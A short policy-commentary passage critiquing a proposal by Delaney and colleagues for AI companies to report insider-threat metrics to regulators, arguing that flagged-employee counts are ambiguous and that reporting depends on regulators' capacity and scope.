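The number of flagged employees is much harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number, together with good vetting and strong deterrents, as evidence of safety. But a company that has ten corrupt employees and catches 10% of them would report one on average, the same as a company that has only one and always catches them. Google would have had nothing to report about Linwei Ding for more than a year while he uploaded its files. A regulator should therefore give more weight to how often the company catches testers who pose as insiders.

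The reports' usefulness would also depend on who reads them. A regulator with few technical staff might file the annex without understanding it, and every official with access to it becomes another person worth bribing. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting cannot replace safeguards and that its value depends on what regulators are able to do with it. They also limit the proposal to harm that insiders do through internal models, so it could exclude an engineer who sold a training method or a manager who took money to approve a release.
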